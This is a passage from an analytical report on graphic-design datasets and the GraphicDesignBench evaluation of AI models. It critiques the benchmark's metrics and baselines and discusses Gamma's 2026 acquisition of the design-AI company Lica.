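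A smaller dataset can be more detailed. *PSDesigner* (Shuai, Tang et al., 2026) presents CreativePSD, a set of 10,454 Photoshop files with an average of 48 layers each. By the paper's count, Crello has an average of four. LICA falls in between, with 16 components per layout, but the comparison is rough because a Photoshop layer can be an adjustment that changes the colours of everything below it without adding an object. CreativePSD also records more than 60 kinds of attribute, including shadows, glows, masks and how layers blend.

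Shuai and colleagues are clearer than Lica about where their files came from, which was the internet and paid collections. Professional annotators then grouped the layers by what they depict. The team made training exercises by damaging the finished files. On the garden slide, for example, a program might move the headline 80 pixels to the right and draw the result. The model would then be trained to give the command that moves the headline back. LICA's records would allow the same exercise, because the renderer can draw any altered version.

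Parser-40K, the set of 41,317 designs in *CreatiParser* (2026), is larger than Crello but keeps much less structure than LICA. It merges each design into a background, a text layer and a single layer for all the stickers, so two stickers in the same design can't move separately.

LICA was no longer the largest such collection by September 2026. *Detect Anything in Graphic Design* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and the design company Canva, describes DAD-10M, a dataset of 10.4 million designs. Just over half are original works with their layers intact. The rest include 2.1 million that a program made by swapping elements for similar ones and 2.8 million flat images that an AI model labelled.

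What others can download is a different matter:

| Dataset | Designs described | Designs released |
|---|---|---|
| DAD-10M | 10,416,655 | 100,000 |
| LICA | 1,550,244 | 1,148 |
| LayerFolio, from *FolioWeaver* | 100,377 | 100,377 |
| Crello | about 23,000 | about 23,000 |

The LICA paper announces the release of 1,000 layouts from all categories. The benchmark's data page gives the exact number as 1,148, or one layout in every 1,350. According to *GDB*, Lica's page for the benchmark's software, the release also includes a table with a row for each layout, the structured files, and the finished pictures and videos. Hirsch and colleagues say the release flattens the groups to make the files simpler to process. However, the later video paper reports components nested inside groups in the public files, so Lica may have changed the release.

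Lica had an obvious reason to hold the rest back, since by 2026 it was working for research labs that were building design models. But the small release limits what others can do with LICA. Wu and colleagues compared training sets of 18,000 designs in their study of synthetic data, and 1,148 real designs would have been of little use for that comparison. They mention LICA in one sentence but don't train on it or include it in their table of datasets, probably because the release was so small, although they don't say so.

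*FolioWeaver* includes LICA in its table and credits it with text descriptions, layout data, categories and human review. It notes one gap, the lack of labels for how components relate to each other. LayerFolio, the dataset from the same paper, has such labels, for example "supported by" for a cup on a table, which lets a program move the cup along with the table. The credit for human review presumably rests on Lica's own account, because outsiders can't inspect the full collection.

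Other researchers have used the released layouts mainly as a test. Zhu and colleagues gave several models flat pictures of designs and asked for a box around every element, including any part hidden under something else. LICA's files record the full size of each component, so boxes around partly hidden elements can be checked. The score combines how many elements a model finds with how many of its boxes are right. On LICA, their model scored 71.0 out of 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 45.9. Their model scored 72.6 on its own test designs but only 57.8 on Crello, so LICA seems to divide designs into elements in much the same way as their collection of designers' work.

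The only published example of large-scale training on LICA comes from Lica itself. For the video paper, Deganutti and colleagues trained a detector on about 500,000 layouts to find the texts and images in each frame of a clip. In tests on correctly rendered videos, it reliably followed 728 of 894 moving components, compared with 266 for the same software without that training. The large number of layered designs clearly helped, but the comparison was an easy one because the other version had been trained on aerial photographs.

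## The GraphicDesignBench tests, April 2026

GraphicDesignBench (GDB), the benchmark that Lica built from LICA layouts, has 49 tasks. Lica's researchers concluded that leading AI models had mostly solved two, partly solved about half, and failed at the rest. The models clearly struggled with precise work. But several of their scores are lower than a program would get by giving the same answer whatever the design, and others seem to depend on how Lica marked the answers.

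The tasks fall into five areas. In an understanding task, a model answers a question about an existing design, such as which font the headline uses. In a generation task, it makes or changes something.

| Area | Understanding tasks | Generation tasks | Unsolved | Partially solved | Mostly solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Typography | 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Vector graphics | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
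| Templates and purpose | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Animation | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Lica calls a task unsolved if the best model scores below 80%, and mostly solved if it scores above 95%. These thresholds are hard to apply to errors measured in pixels or seconds, so the labels depend partly on judgement. For example, adding styled text to a design counts as partially solved, although the best model's text overlapped the correct area by only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's conclusion gives 22 unsolved tasks, but its list has 23. The paper also lists a partially solved "content swap" task that its section on templates doesn't describe, so the table above omits it.

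Most understanding tasks in layout and typography use 989 LICA layouts. The generation tasks often use 100 designs and sometimes only 10. The language models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image made the pictures, and versions of Sora and Veo made the videos. All are commercial models that newer ones have since replaced. For some tasks, Lica reports only the better of the two Gemini language models, which in effect gives Google two attempts.

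### Scoring the position of a box

In several layout tasks, a model must draw a box around a component or choose where one should go. Lica scores the box by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the model's box and the correct box share, divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

Take a button 100 pixels wide and 40 high, with an area of 4,000 pixels:

| Model's box | Shared area | Area covered together | IoU |
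|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1.00 |
| 20 pixels too far right | 80 × 40 = 3,200 | 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,200 = 4,800 | 0.67 |
| 40 pixels too far right | 60 × 40 = 2,400 | 4,000 + 4,000 − 2,400 = 5,600 | 0.43 |

If the box is the right size but shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, the IoU is (1 − s)/(1 + s), so a shift of one third of the width gives an IoU of 0.5.

In the component detection task, a model has to find every component in a design and give its type. A box counts as correct if the type is right and the IoU is at least 0.5. This is strict for small components. The box for a 100-pixel icon can be at most 33 pixels off, which is less than 2% of the width of the garden slide. A box placed 2 pixels too low on a decorative line 4 pixels high fails, with an IoU of 0.33.

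The best score was GPT-5.4's 6.4% mAP, or mean average precision. Average precision combines precision, the share of the model's boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of the real components that it found, so the score doesn't mean that the model found 6.4% of the components. The usual method sorts the boxes from most to least confident and averages the precision as recall rises. mAP is the mean of the results for the four component types.

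Lica asked the models for boxes and types but not for confidence scores, so the program can't sort the boxes by confidence. When the boxes are in arbitrary order, average precision is roughly precision times recall. A model that finds a quarter of the components and gets a quarter of its boxes right would therefore score about 0.25 × 0.25, or 6%. Its performance would still be poor, but much better than the headline figure suggests.

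Some of the correct answers also can't be determined from the finished picture, and the models received nothing else. The component types come from the LICA file, and an icon can look the same whether the file stores it as an image or as a vector graphic. The "Shop now" button is one group in the file, but someone looking at the picture could reasonably call it a label and a rectangle.

Results in an appendix to the paper suggest that models can locate text well, even though the paper says that a model "simply does not know where things are" well enough to act on a request such as moving the third image to the left. Lica needed a tool to find text in pictures so that it could score other tasks, and tried three of the models on 100 designs. GPT-5.4's boxes had an average IoU of 0.86, Claude's 0.81 and Gemini Pro's 0.73. Dividing a whole crowded page into the same pieces as the designer's file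 seems to be harder.

In another task, Lica removed a component from a design, gave the model the component and the rest of the design as separate pictures, and asked for the component's position. Gemini Pro did best, with a mean IoU of 0.24. A box of the right size gets that score if it is shifted sideways by 61% of its width. Individual results could also have varied widely, since one perfect placement and three complete misses average 0.25. When several components were missing, the best mean IoU was 0.20.

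But there is often more than one good position. Lica also had an AI judge compare each completed design with the original, and the judge picked Gemini's version 31% of the time. Choosing at random would give about 50%. So a fair number of placements that scored badly on IoU probably looked fine.

### Guesses that match or beat the models

Lica gives simple baselines for a few tasks but not for most of the questions about layout and typography. The paper does say how common each answer is, so it is easy to work out what a program would score by always giving the most common one:

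| Question | Best model | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| What type of component is this? | 46.1% (GPT-5.4) | 41.5% ("text") |
| Is this image rotated? | 80.0% (GPT-5.4) | 84.4% ("no") |
| Does this image have a special crop shape? | 76.9% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 91.8% ("no") |
| Is this image in a decorative frame? | 84.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 85.0% ("no") |
| Is this text curved? | 99.5% (GPT-5.4) | 99.0% ("no") |
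| How heavy is this font? | 55.2% (GPT-5.4) | about 50% ("regular") |

*PosterIQ* (2026), a benchmark for posters, rescales its multiple-choice scores so that random guessing gets zero. The usual method is to subtract the guessing score, then divide by 100 minus the guessing score. For component type, which has four options, that gives (46.1 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 28%. If the baseline is instead always answering "text", which scores 41.5%, the result is (46.1 − 41.5)/(100 − 41.5), or 8%. Claude's rescaled score on frames is slightly negative.

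Accuracy is a bad measure for such lopsided questions, and it can also hide real ability. Claude found 52% of the framed images, and about half of the frames it reported were real, whereas a program that always answers "no" finds none. Of the 26 curved texts, Claude found 24, GPT-5.4 found 23 and the Gemini models found none. The models' rotation results look only slightly better on closer inspection. Half of the rotated images are turned by 87 degrees or more, and GPT-5.4, the best model, was off by 69 degrees on average.

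The models' results were similarly spread when they counted the components in a design. A typical design has 12 components, and the average is 15.7. GPT-5.4 was off by 5.8 on average and the Gemini models by more than 12. A model that answered "one" every time would be off by about 14.7.

Readers cannot tell from the paper how well the models put components in layer order, because it explains the measure, Kendall's tau, in two incompatible ways. Gemini Flash-Lite had the best score, 0.567. The main text describes tau as the share of pairs in the right order, with about 0.5 for guessing, so 0.567 would be barely better than chance. The appendix gives the standard formula, which is the number of right pairs minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of pairs. By that formula, guessing scores zero and 0.567 means that 78% of the pairs were right.

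### Scores below chance

A few scores are too low for poor visual perception alone to explain. When Lica asked for a design's proportions, GPT-5.4 was right 93.9% of the time, Gemini Pro 24.5% and Claude 9.3%. Always answering 16:9 would have scored 34.8%, and picking at random from the ten options would have scored 10%. Claude also scored only 7.2% on component type, which had four options. Yet it was the best model at spotting frames and sorting designs into categories, which would be odd if it couldn't tell a square from a widescreen slide.

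The answer format is the most likely cause. The prompts for both questions tell the model to reply with only the answer. If the marking program looks for an exact match, a correct answer gets no credit when the model explains itself first. Lica had a similar problem when it asked models to describe a design's purpose, and it left Gemini Pro's results out of the table because the model's long reasoning had lowered its scores. On text colour, Gemini Pro returned several empty answers and Flash-Lite answered "black" whatever the colour was.

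This remains a guess without the share of unreadable answers for each model. A wrong format matters to a developer whose software needs a one-word answer, but it is usually much easier to fix than misreading a design.

Formatting may also explain why no model got any of the 2,568 texts in one task completely right. Models had to divide each text into style ranges, like the yellow "Monday" in the garden slide, and give each range's font, weight, size and colour. The prompt specifies colour codes such as #010101, but elsewhere the paper prints a correct colour as rgb(1,1,1). These are the same colour, but a program that compares them as plain text would never find a match. The models did find where the ranges start and end, with a best average overlap of 0.982. That score isn't very impressive, because all but 19 of the texts have only one range. If that range is usually the whole text, a model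 could do about as well by always selecting the whole text.

### Fonts, colours and categories

GPT-5.4 named the right font 23.7% of the time and Claude 0.6%. The test includes 167 font families, and only the exact name counts. When GPT-5.4 answered Cormorant Garamond for text set in Lora, it got the general style right, since both are serif fonts, but it scored zero, just as it would have for choosing a heavy poster font.

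GPT-5.4 did better on colour, where 63.3% of its answers were acceptable by Lica's standard, meaning they differed from the correct colour by less than 5 on a scale designed to approximate human perception. Its font sizes were off by 9 pixels on average, which would be noticeable on a 72-pixel headline. Claude was the best at recognising text alignment, scoring 86.1%.

Lica had no scores from human designers to compare these with, though it said in April that an evaluation was under way. People don't necessarily do better on the "unsolved" tasks, since few designers could name one of 167 fonts from a picture without looking it up. The paper's claim that 22 tasks show no meaningful progress beyond chance can't be right, because the unsolved group includes font recognition, where random guessing would score 0.6%.

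Another unsolved task is sorting designs by category, such as menus or business cards. Without a list of categories to choose from, GPT-5.4 scored 11.4%, partly because "social media graphic" counted as wrong for an Instagram post. With a list, it scored 55.8%, and Claude scored highest at 78.7%, just below the threshold for a partially solved task.

### Making and editing designs

Lica asked two image models to make complete layouts from a written request that specified the exact wording. Text-recognition software then correctly read 75.4% of the text in GPT-Image-1.5's layouts and 72.6% in Gemini Flash Image's. In its paper, Lica concluded that the models got about one text in four wrong.

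The text-recognition software may have caused some of those errors. In Lica's follow-up paper on video, from May 2026, Deganutti and colleagues ran text recognition on reference videos whose text was known to be correct. It read only 65.9% of the texts without a mistake, while a language model read 94.0%. GPT-Image-1.5 therefore probably got more than 75.4% of its text right, though the two error rates can't simply be subtracted because the designs were different.

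Editing text in a flat picture starts with removing the old words and filling in the background. Both image models removed about 95% of the text in Lica's test. GPT-Image-1.5 removed slightly more than Gemini but filled in the background much less accurately, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 16.6 decibels compared with Gemini's 30.2, or about 23 times the squared error. Both models also changed parts of the picture that Lica had told them to leave alone.

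Putting text back was even harder. Gemini did better, but it used the right font in only 46.8% of cases, and the new text often extended beyond its assigned area.

Lica asked the models to turn 13 tall designs into square ones. GPT-Image-1.5 kept the text correct in all 13 but kept all the main elements in only three. Gemini kept all the main elements in all 13 and the text correct in 12. With so few designs, one or two different examples could change these results a lot.

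For vector graphics, Lica had language models write SVG code and compared the result with the original picture. The score, structural similarity (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small areas, and 1 means identical. GPT-5.4 scored 0.918 when given a picture to copy and 0.733 when given only a description. The lower score is unsurprising, since a phrase such as "a green leaf" fits many different drawings. Oddly, the model scored lower with both the picture and the description (0.870) than with the picture alone.

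A high score means that the drawing looks right, but the code may still be hard to edit. A leaf made of one outline and a leaf made of 300 fragments can look identical. *SVG-Score* (2026), a September paper on training AI judges with human ratings of vector graphics, acknowledges the same limit in its own scores, which don't cover editability or how the file organises its layers.

Lica also tested how well models work with a graphic's code. Given only the code, models correctly answered up to 93.7% of multiple-choice questions about what the graphic depicts and up to 87.0% of those about its appearance. They were worse at shrinking files than SVGO, a free tool made for that purpose. SVGO cut the files to 62.6% of their original size, while the best model cut them only to 87.0%. In the repair task, Gemini's corrected files were 93.2% the same as the originals. But Lica had damaged each file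 in only about five to seven places, so returning the broken file unchanged might have scored just as well.

### Templates and a simple list of fonts

Lica considers two tasks mostly solved, and both involve recognising layouts from the same template. In one, a model decides whether two layouts share a template. Gemini was right for 96.7% of 1,000 pairs.

Lica compared this with a method called font Jaccard, which divides the number of fonts two layouts share by the number of different fonts they use in total. A slide in Lato and Lora and another in Lato, Lora and Roboto share two fonts out of three, so they score 0.67. The method labels a pair "same template" if the score is high enough. It was right for 97.7% of the pairs, ten more than Gemini. The models had the files as well as the pictures, so they could have compared the fonts too.

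GPT-5.4 scored only 62.6% because it answered "different" for 874 pairs, 374 of which matched. It was right about the 126 pairs it called matching. It could clearly recognise templates, because it scored 99.4% on the second task, which involved ranking 20 layouts by their similarity to another. The paper says that the font method equals or beats the language models on every such task, but the method scored 96.3% on this one, behind both GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

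The other template tasks are closer to everyday design work. In one, Lica removed the fonts, sizes and colours from a layout file and asked the model to restore them, using other layouts from the same template as a guide. GPT-5.4 returned a usable file 94.3% of the time and Gemini Pro 55.0%. In the usable files, both chose the right font for about 96% of the texts. Across all attempts, including those that produced no usable file, GPT-5.4 got about 91% of the fonts right and Gemini about 53%. GPT-5.4 was less accurate on colour, getting 77.1% right in its usable files.

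Lica gave the same job to image models, which had to draw the finished layout. Their results were less like the originals. In one example, Gemini's image model replaced a question about working from home with "What is COVID-19?". A language model can make that mistake too, but a program can catch it by comparing the words in the two files.

### Animation

The animation tests had the lowest scores and the most doubtful measurements. Lica used 100 animated designs for the understanding tasks. Gemini received the videos, while GPT-5.4 and Claude received still frames taken at regular intervals.

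One task was to put four shuffled frames in order. There are 24 possible orders, so random guessing is right 4.2% of the time. GPT-5.4 did best, with 16%. Most of this came from identifying the first frame, which it did in 80% of cases. Doing that and ordering the other three frames at random would give the correct order in 13% of cases (80%/6).

Deganutti and colleagues found that most LICA animations move a component into place in about a second or less and then leave it still. Later frames in such a clip look the same, so it may often be impossible to work out their order.

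Naming the type of motion was harder, and the best model, Claude, was right for 10.7% of the moving components. Some of LICA's 32 motions look alike, and a half-second movement can easily fall between two still frames. Some of the dataset's reference answers may also be wrong, as the mixed-up timings in the fashion clip suggest.

GPT-5.4 and Claude also did badly at judging video length, with an average error of more than six seconds. The paper attributes this to the lack of an "internal clock", but nobody can tell whether a set of still pictures covers five seconds or fifteen unless the pictures come with times, and the paper doesn't mention any. Gemini had the full videos and still missed by more than two seconds in over half the cases.

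GPT-5.4 always correctly identified when the movement started in designs with only one moving component, but the paper acknowledges that the answer was almost always zero.

The video models had to animate a still design in a specified way. Veo 2 produced the right motion in six of ten cases and Sora 2 in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Video models also had to make short advertisements from a written brief, again with ten examples. In these, 78.8% of Sora 2's text was correct, compared with 68.7% of Veo 3.1's.

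In May 2026 Deganutti and colleagues replaced the human scoring with programs and tested Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 on 136 layouts. They also ran the programs on correct reference videos, which should get full marks but scored 0.69 out of 1 for type of motion. Veo scored 0.66 and Sora 0.62, but their scores cover only about half of the components, because the software lost track of the others.

The direction scores were even less reliable. Across all components, the correct reference videos scored 18.3% for direction, while Sora's flawed copies scored 32.1%, so these scores can't be used to choose between models. The text results were clearer. A language model could exactly read 94.0% of the texts in the reference videos, 67.1% in Sora's and 41.6% in Veo's.

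### Comparing with an original or asking people

Most GDB tasks score a model against an original design whose file Lica has. The main alternative is to show people two designs and ask which they prefer. Design Arena does this with public votes, and argues in its pitch on Y Combinator's site that AI companies have little reason to improve a model's taste while no benchmark measures it.

The Elo formula from chess is a common way to turn such votes into a ranking. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A model with a 100-point lead is therefore expected to win about 64% of the comparisons. The method needs no correct answer, so it works for requests that many different designs could satisfy.

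Scoring against an original doesn't handle such requests well. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music festival poster, which could rely on photography, abstract shapes or lettering. A good poster in one style would look nothing like an original in another. Similarly, in GDB's task about restoring a layout's style, two language models produced consistent designs but assigned the colours differently from the original, and scored 0.37 and 0.32 on SSIM. The image models scored 0.53 and 0.46, even though one design had an inconsistent style and the other had the wrong words.

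But preference judgments can miss serious mistakes. When GPT-Image-1.5 turned 13 tall designs into square ones, Lica's AI judge preferred its version to the designer's in eight cases. The model had lost at least one main element in ten of the 13, so at least five of the preferred designs lacked one. People who haven't seen the original could make the same mistake as the judge, though a customer would notice that their logo was missing.

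*SVG-Score* and *SVGFaith* (2026) illustrate the disagreement over whether a drawing's general quality should count. *SVG-Score* follows human ratings and considers clarity and graphic quality when two drawings match the request about equally well. *SVGFaith* is meant to measure only whether a drawing contains what was requested, and treats general quality as a possible distortion.

Comparison with an original suits questions that have a definite answer, such as whether the headline is in Lato. For a new poster, human preference is more informative, ideally combined with a check that the required words and logo are there. Comparison suits most of GDB's understanding tasks, while many of its generation tasks would benefit from both methods. Lica agrees that the benchmark largely lacks professional designers' opinions.

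### Results since April 2026

The newest scores based on GDB's own metrics appear to come from September 2026, and they cover different models. Deganutti, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *GDB-Reward*, used eight of the measures to train a small language model to write better prompts for image models. It works in four steps:

1. The language model reads a LICA file and writes several prompts for the same design.
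2. An image model, which stays unchanged, draws a picture from each prompt.
3. The metrics give every picture a combined score between 0 and 1.
4. Training makes prompts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

If four prompts score 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.75, for example, the average is 0.60 and training favours only the last.

With the image model FLUX.2, the combined score rose from 0.560 to 0.647, out of a maximum of 0.758. The pictures had more accurate colours, and their component counts were closer to the original. But text accuracy stayed at 0.87, and structural similarity (SSIM) fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.735. The biggest gain was on ImageReward, a program that predicts which picture people will like. According to the paper, general preference models judge design poorly, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the scoring programs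 rather than from better designs.

For component detection, the closest newer result is GPT-5.5's score of 45.9 out of 100 in Zhu and colleagues' September test. That test uses a different scale from Lica's, so the increase from GPT-5.4's 6.4% may overstate the improvement. If Zhu and colleagues used the usual average of precision and recall, a model with 25% precision and 25% recall would score 25 on their scale and about 6 on Lica's.

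Newer image models still had trouble with precise changes in June 2026. *PaintBench* (2026) includes 600 chart-editing problems, such as adding a bar or changing a colour, and a program checks the result. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 15.9% and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 15.6%. The problems test the same ability as GDB, to change one thing and leave the rest alone, though they aren't part of it.

Results on open-ended design were more favourable in November. Chen and colleagues wrote 403 briefs based on award-winning works and had six newer image models respond to them. An AI judge scored the models' designs and the winning works separately. Only ArtArk had a higher average score than the award winners, and all six models scored below the winners on originality. The benchmark's code is in an online account called ArtArk-AI, so the researchers seem to have tested their own model.

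Other developers can use Lica's software to run 45 of GDB's 49 tasks. The software leaves out layer order, which has two definitions of its score, and image rotation, crop shape and frame detection, where always answering "no" beats every model. Lica has also converted the benchmark into 33,786 separate tasks for Harbor, a system for running AI tests.

Future scores should be read with some caution, because Lica publishes the expected answers with the prompts. A model trained on them could score well without understanding design any better. Lica could check for this by writing new questions about the roughly 1.5 million LICA layouts it hasn't released.

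## The acquisition of August 2026

Gamma and Lica haven't disclosed the price of the August 2026 deal, or whether Gamma paid in cash or in its own shares.

Gamma and Lica haven't disclosed the structure of the deal, and "acquisition" can describe several arrangements, so it's unclear what Gamma now owns. If Gamma bought Lica's shares, it got the whole company, including the unreleased designs, the customer contracts and any dispute over where the designs came from. If it bought assets, it could have taken only what it wanted, such as the rendering engine. Or it may have hired the team and licensed the technology, in which case Lica still exists as a company with very little in it.

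The deal could easily have been small for Gamma. Lica had raised a $4 million seed round, about what Gamma earns from subscriptions every two weeks at its November 2025 rate. At Gamma's $2.1 billion valuation, $4 million in shares would be 0.19% of the company, and $40 million would be under 2%.

### What became of Lica

Lica's founders became the heads of Gamma's design research lab. Lica's papers from spring 2026 have seven other authors: Elad Hirsch, Shubham Yadav, Mohit Garg, Adrienne Deganutti, Haonan Zhu, Jaejung Seol and Dingning Cao. It isn't publicly known how many of them joined Gamma, or in what roles.

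Mehta and Deganutti published *GDB-Reward* in September, a month after the deal. The paper lists both under "Lica World", the name Lica uses in its papers, and also lists Deganutti under the University of Surrey. They probably wrote it before the deal and kept the old affiliation, but the listing would also fit Lica continuing as a separate unit inside Gamma. The investor South Park Commons also describes Lica in the present tense, with no open roles, though investors' pages often go out of date.

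Neither company has said publicly whether shops can still use Lica's advertising software, whether its tool for making AI images editable will become part of Gamma, or whether Lica will keep working for research labs. Those labs may be less willing to share their plans with a team inside Gamma, which buys AI models and might one day train its own.

More is known about the data and the benchmark, because Lica had already released parts of both. Zhu and colleagues tested their model on the 1,148 public layouts in September, after the acquisition. The other 1,549,096 layouts are more valuable, but it isn't known whether Gamma owns them, has a licence to them or is training on them.

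### The lab's aims and Lica's earlier work

The lab says it aims to make presentations that are more interactive, combine several media, adapt to their audience and stay editable. These aims are close to Lica's original idea of letting people choose their format. Lica's later research covers some of the four aims much more than others.

The acquisition helps most with keeping designs editable. Lica has the structured files and an engine to draw them, and several GDB tasks test whether a model can restyle or repair such a file. Hirsch and colleagues describe layouts as "editable design programs" that people and models refine together. But none of GDB's 49 tasks involves a long series of edits to one design, in which small faults would build up.

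Gamma's card format is a bigger obstacle. A Gamma card stacks its contents, so LICA's fixed positions don't carry over directly. A program could convert the garden slide fairly easily by making the photo the card's background and sorting the other components by their distance from the top, which would put the headline above the button. A poster with a headline behind a product photo has no such order. Gamma would have to drop the overlap or let its cards hold freely placed components, which its founders had deliberately avoided.

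Lica has also done a fair amount of work on combining media. Its engine draws video as well as still pages, and the LICA dataset includes animated presentations and slide transitions such as crossfades and wipes. The dataset also has about 619 animations in Lottie, a format that stores a moving drawing as instructions instead of video frames. All of them are decorative, such as cartoon animals and ornamental frames.

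The dataset's description doesn't mention sound, and the tests don't cover sound or whether a video is coherent from one scene to the next. In the GDB paper, Deganutti and colleagues tested only videos with a single layout. They left consistent branding across scenes and the allocation of content to the right scene for later work, though a presentation that mixes slides and video needs both.

Lica's data for adapting designs to an audience includes user intents, as well as templates that show how one style can be used for different content. It doesn't include the same message designed for two audiences, such as a budget for the board and for new employees, or any record of how people reacted. Deganutti and colleagues acknowledge that GDB leaves out accessibility requirements and the visual styles of particular cultures. For example, GDB doesn't check whether a slide's text is large enough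 and its contrast strong enough for people with poor eyesight.

Gamma can't fully make up for this with its own data. It can see what authors keep, change and delete, but a deck that satisfies its author may still bore the audience. Gamma would need to know what readers did, such as where they stopped reading.

Lica's work helps least with interactivity. LICA's animations run on a timer, and Hirsch and colleagues describe no component that responds to a click. Gamma had a head start, since its cards could already hold live spreadsheets and design mockups in 2021. Interactive slides are hard to test because each can have many states. If a viewer can open or close five panels independently, the slide has 2⁵ = 32 states, and text could overflow in any of them.

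Newer benchmarks don't solve this problem. In *DesignTaste*, Chen and colleagues suggest that models represent interactive or moving work by "one representative screen or frame". That makes the designs easy to compare but leaves out the interaction.

### What each company gains

The acquisition gives Gamma researchers, data and tests, much of which it had previously done without. Sequoia Capital's *Scaling the ‘Cursor for Slides’ to $50M ARR* summarizes an interview with Gamma's co-founder Jon Noronha and credits the product's quality to constant A/B testing, in which a company gives two versions to different users and compares what they do. Gamma trusted these tests more than benchmarks made for other fields. It also found that better prompts gave more reliable results than fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples.

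Gamma has so many users that its A/B tests can detect very small improvements. Suppose half of all users keep their first draft, and a new prompt might raise that to 51%. A common rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group is 16 × p(1 − p)/d², where p is the starting share and d is the difference to detect. That gives 16 × 0.25/0.0001, or 40,000 in each group. People make about a million pieces a day with Gamma, so it could collect the 80,000 results in roughly two hours if each came from a different user.

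But some users get the worse version, and the result doesn't show what was wrong with it. Automatic checks like Lica's can run before anyone sees the slide and identify specific faults, such as a headline that overflows its box. They would be especially useful for documents that other software creates through Gamma's API.

*GDB-Reward* fits Gamma's way of working well, because a company that rents its image models usually can't retrain them but can change the prompts. Deganutti and colleagues trained their prompt writer by adjusting only 29.1 million parameters added to a language model of about 9 billion. With the older image model FLUX.1, the text accuracy score rose from 0.446 to 0.643.

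Three of the eight measures compare the result with an original design, so they cannot be used when a Gamma user asks for a new slide. The other five need at most the intended words, colours and number of components, which Gamma's software could supply. The method produces flat pictures, so it suits illustrations inside a card better than the whole card.

Lica, which has changed its target customers several times since 2023, gains users and steady funding. At Gamma, its founders can test ideas on people who already make presentations, and subscriptions pay for the research. In exchange, Lica loses its independence, including the freedom to sell the same research to Gamma's competitors.

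### Investors on both sides

Accel led Lica's seed round and took part in all three of Gamma's large funding rounds. The other shared investor is South Park Commons, a community and investment fund for people starting companies, often before they have settled on an idea. South Park Commons' *Gamma* shows that Gamma is in the fund's portfolio.

A shared investor can introduce two companies and vouch for each to the other. It also has mixed interests when they negotiate. Suppose Accel owned 20% of Lica and 10% of Gamma. These percentages are invented, as the real ones aren't public. Each extra $1 million in the price would bring Accel $200,000 as a seller and cost it $100,000 as a part-owner of the buyer, so it would gain $100,000 overall. Gamma's employees would simply lose if the price were too high, because they own shares only in the buyer. (The calculation is less simple if different Accel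 funds hold the two stakes, since each fund has its own investors to answer to.)

Gamma may have bought Lica for its technology, or the companies' shared investors may have helped find a buyer for a small team that was running out of money.

Lica's finances give the second reading some support. Its last known funding round raised $4 million in December 2024, 20 months before the deal. Over that time, the money would pay for 12 people who each cost $200,000 a year, with nothing left for computing or for the annotators and reviewers who worked on 1.55 million layouts. Lica had customers and may have had money from an earlier round, but its revenue isn't public. By summer 2026 it probably needed either good sales or new investors.

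Gamma probably wanted Lica mainly for its people, who knew how to build design data and tests. It put two founders in charge of research on subjects Lica had worked on for years, when it could have given them ordinary product jobs if it had only been doing its investors a favour. The technology itself is a less convincing reason, because LICA's fixed positions don't match Gamma's cards. Accel probably made the deal easier, and Lica's need for money may have made it cheaper.

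Several facts would help settle the question if they became public:

| Evidence | If Gamma wanted the technology | If investors placed the team |
|---|---|---|
| Price | well above $4 million, perhaps with rival bidders | near or below $4 million |
| Researchers | most of the seven joined | only the founders joined |
| Lica's engine and data | Gamma's products use them | Gamma leaves them unused |
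| The lab after a year | it has hired and published | Gamma has merged it into a product team |

The price alone would be the least reliable evidence, because buyers often count founders' future pay as part of it. Gamma's use of Lica's engine or data would be the strongest, since a company rarely rebuilds a product around software it took on as a favour. Gamma's first big release after the deal is weak evidence. *Gamma ravamps presentation platform to make output look more human* (Gillin, 2026) reported it on 6 October, only about two months after the purchase, so most of the work had probably started before the deal.

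### How other buyers treated products and teams

Figma, which makes design software, bought the Tel Aviv startup Weavy in October 2025. Weavy's tool lets designers connect several image and video models on one canvas and edit the results. About 20 people joined Figma, which renamed the tool Figma Weave and kept it running as a separate product at first. So Weavy's customers knew what would happen to their work, and outsiders could see that Figma wanted the product as well as the team.

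The only visible result of the Lica acquisition is Gamma's new lab. There is no renamed product for outsiders to try, so the deal looks more like hiring a research team than buying a product. Gamma may still use Lica's software, because a rendering engine can run inside another product without users noticing.

Figma also bought Bud in 2026. Mistral, a French AI model developer, made a similar move into design software that September by buying Pimento. *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026* (Dina, 2026) describes Pimento as a startup that uses generative AI to produce advertising material, which was also Lica's business in 2025. Mistral has its own models and could use Pimento to sell them to advertisers, whereas Gamma already had customers and was looking for ways to improve what those customers make. It is too early to tell whether Pimento's product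 will survive under its own name, and its team could work on Mistral's models instead.

### The benchmark's independence

At least one of GDB's authors now works for a company that sells design software, which creates a conflict of interest. Mehta could help decide which tasks count as good design while Gamma competes on those tasks. For example, a new version of GDB might give more weight to text that fits its box, which Gamma's cards handle well, and less to free placement, which they don't allow. Even if each choice were reasonable, the overall result could still favour Gamma.

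Lica had a conflict of interest before the deal too. Everyone who wrote the GDB paper worked there, and the company helped research labs improve their design models, so a finding that leading models fail at design was good advertising for that service. The concern has some practical basis, because several of GDB's "unsolved" labels rested on scores that a fixed answer would match or beat. After the deal, the incentive is different because Gamma benefits if its own product looks good or if rivals look bad.

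So far GDB has compared AI models, not finished products such as Gamma or its competitor Canva. The conflict would become much more serious if Gamma used the benchmark in its marketing or added rival products to it.

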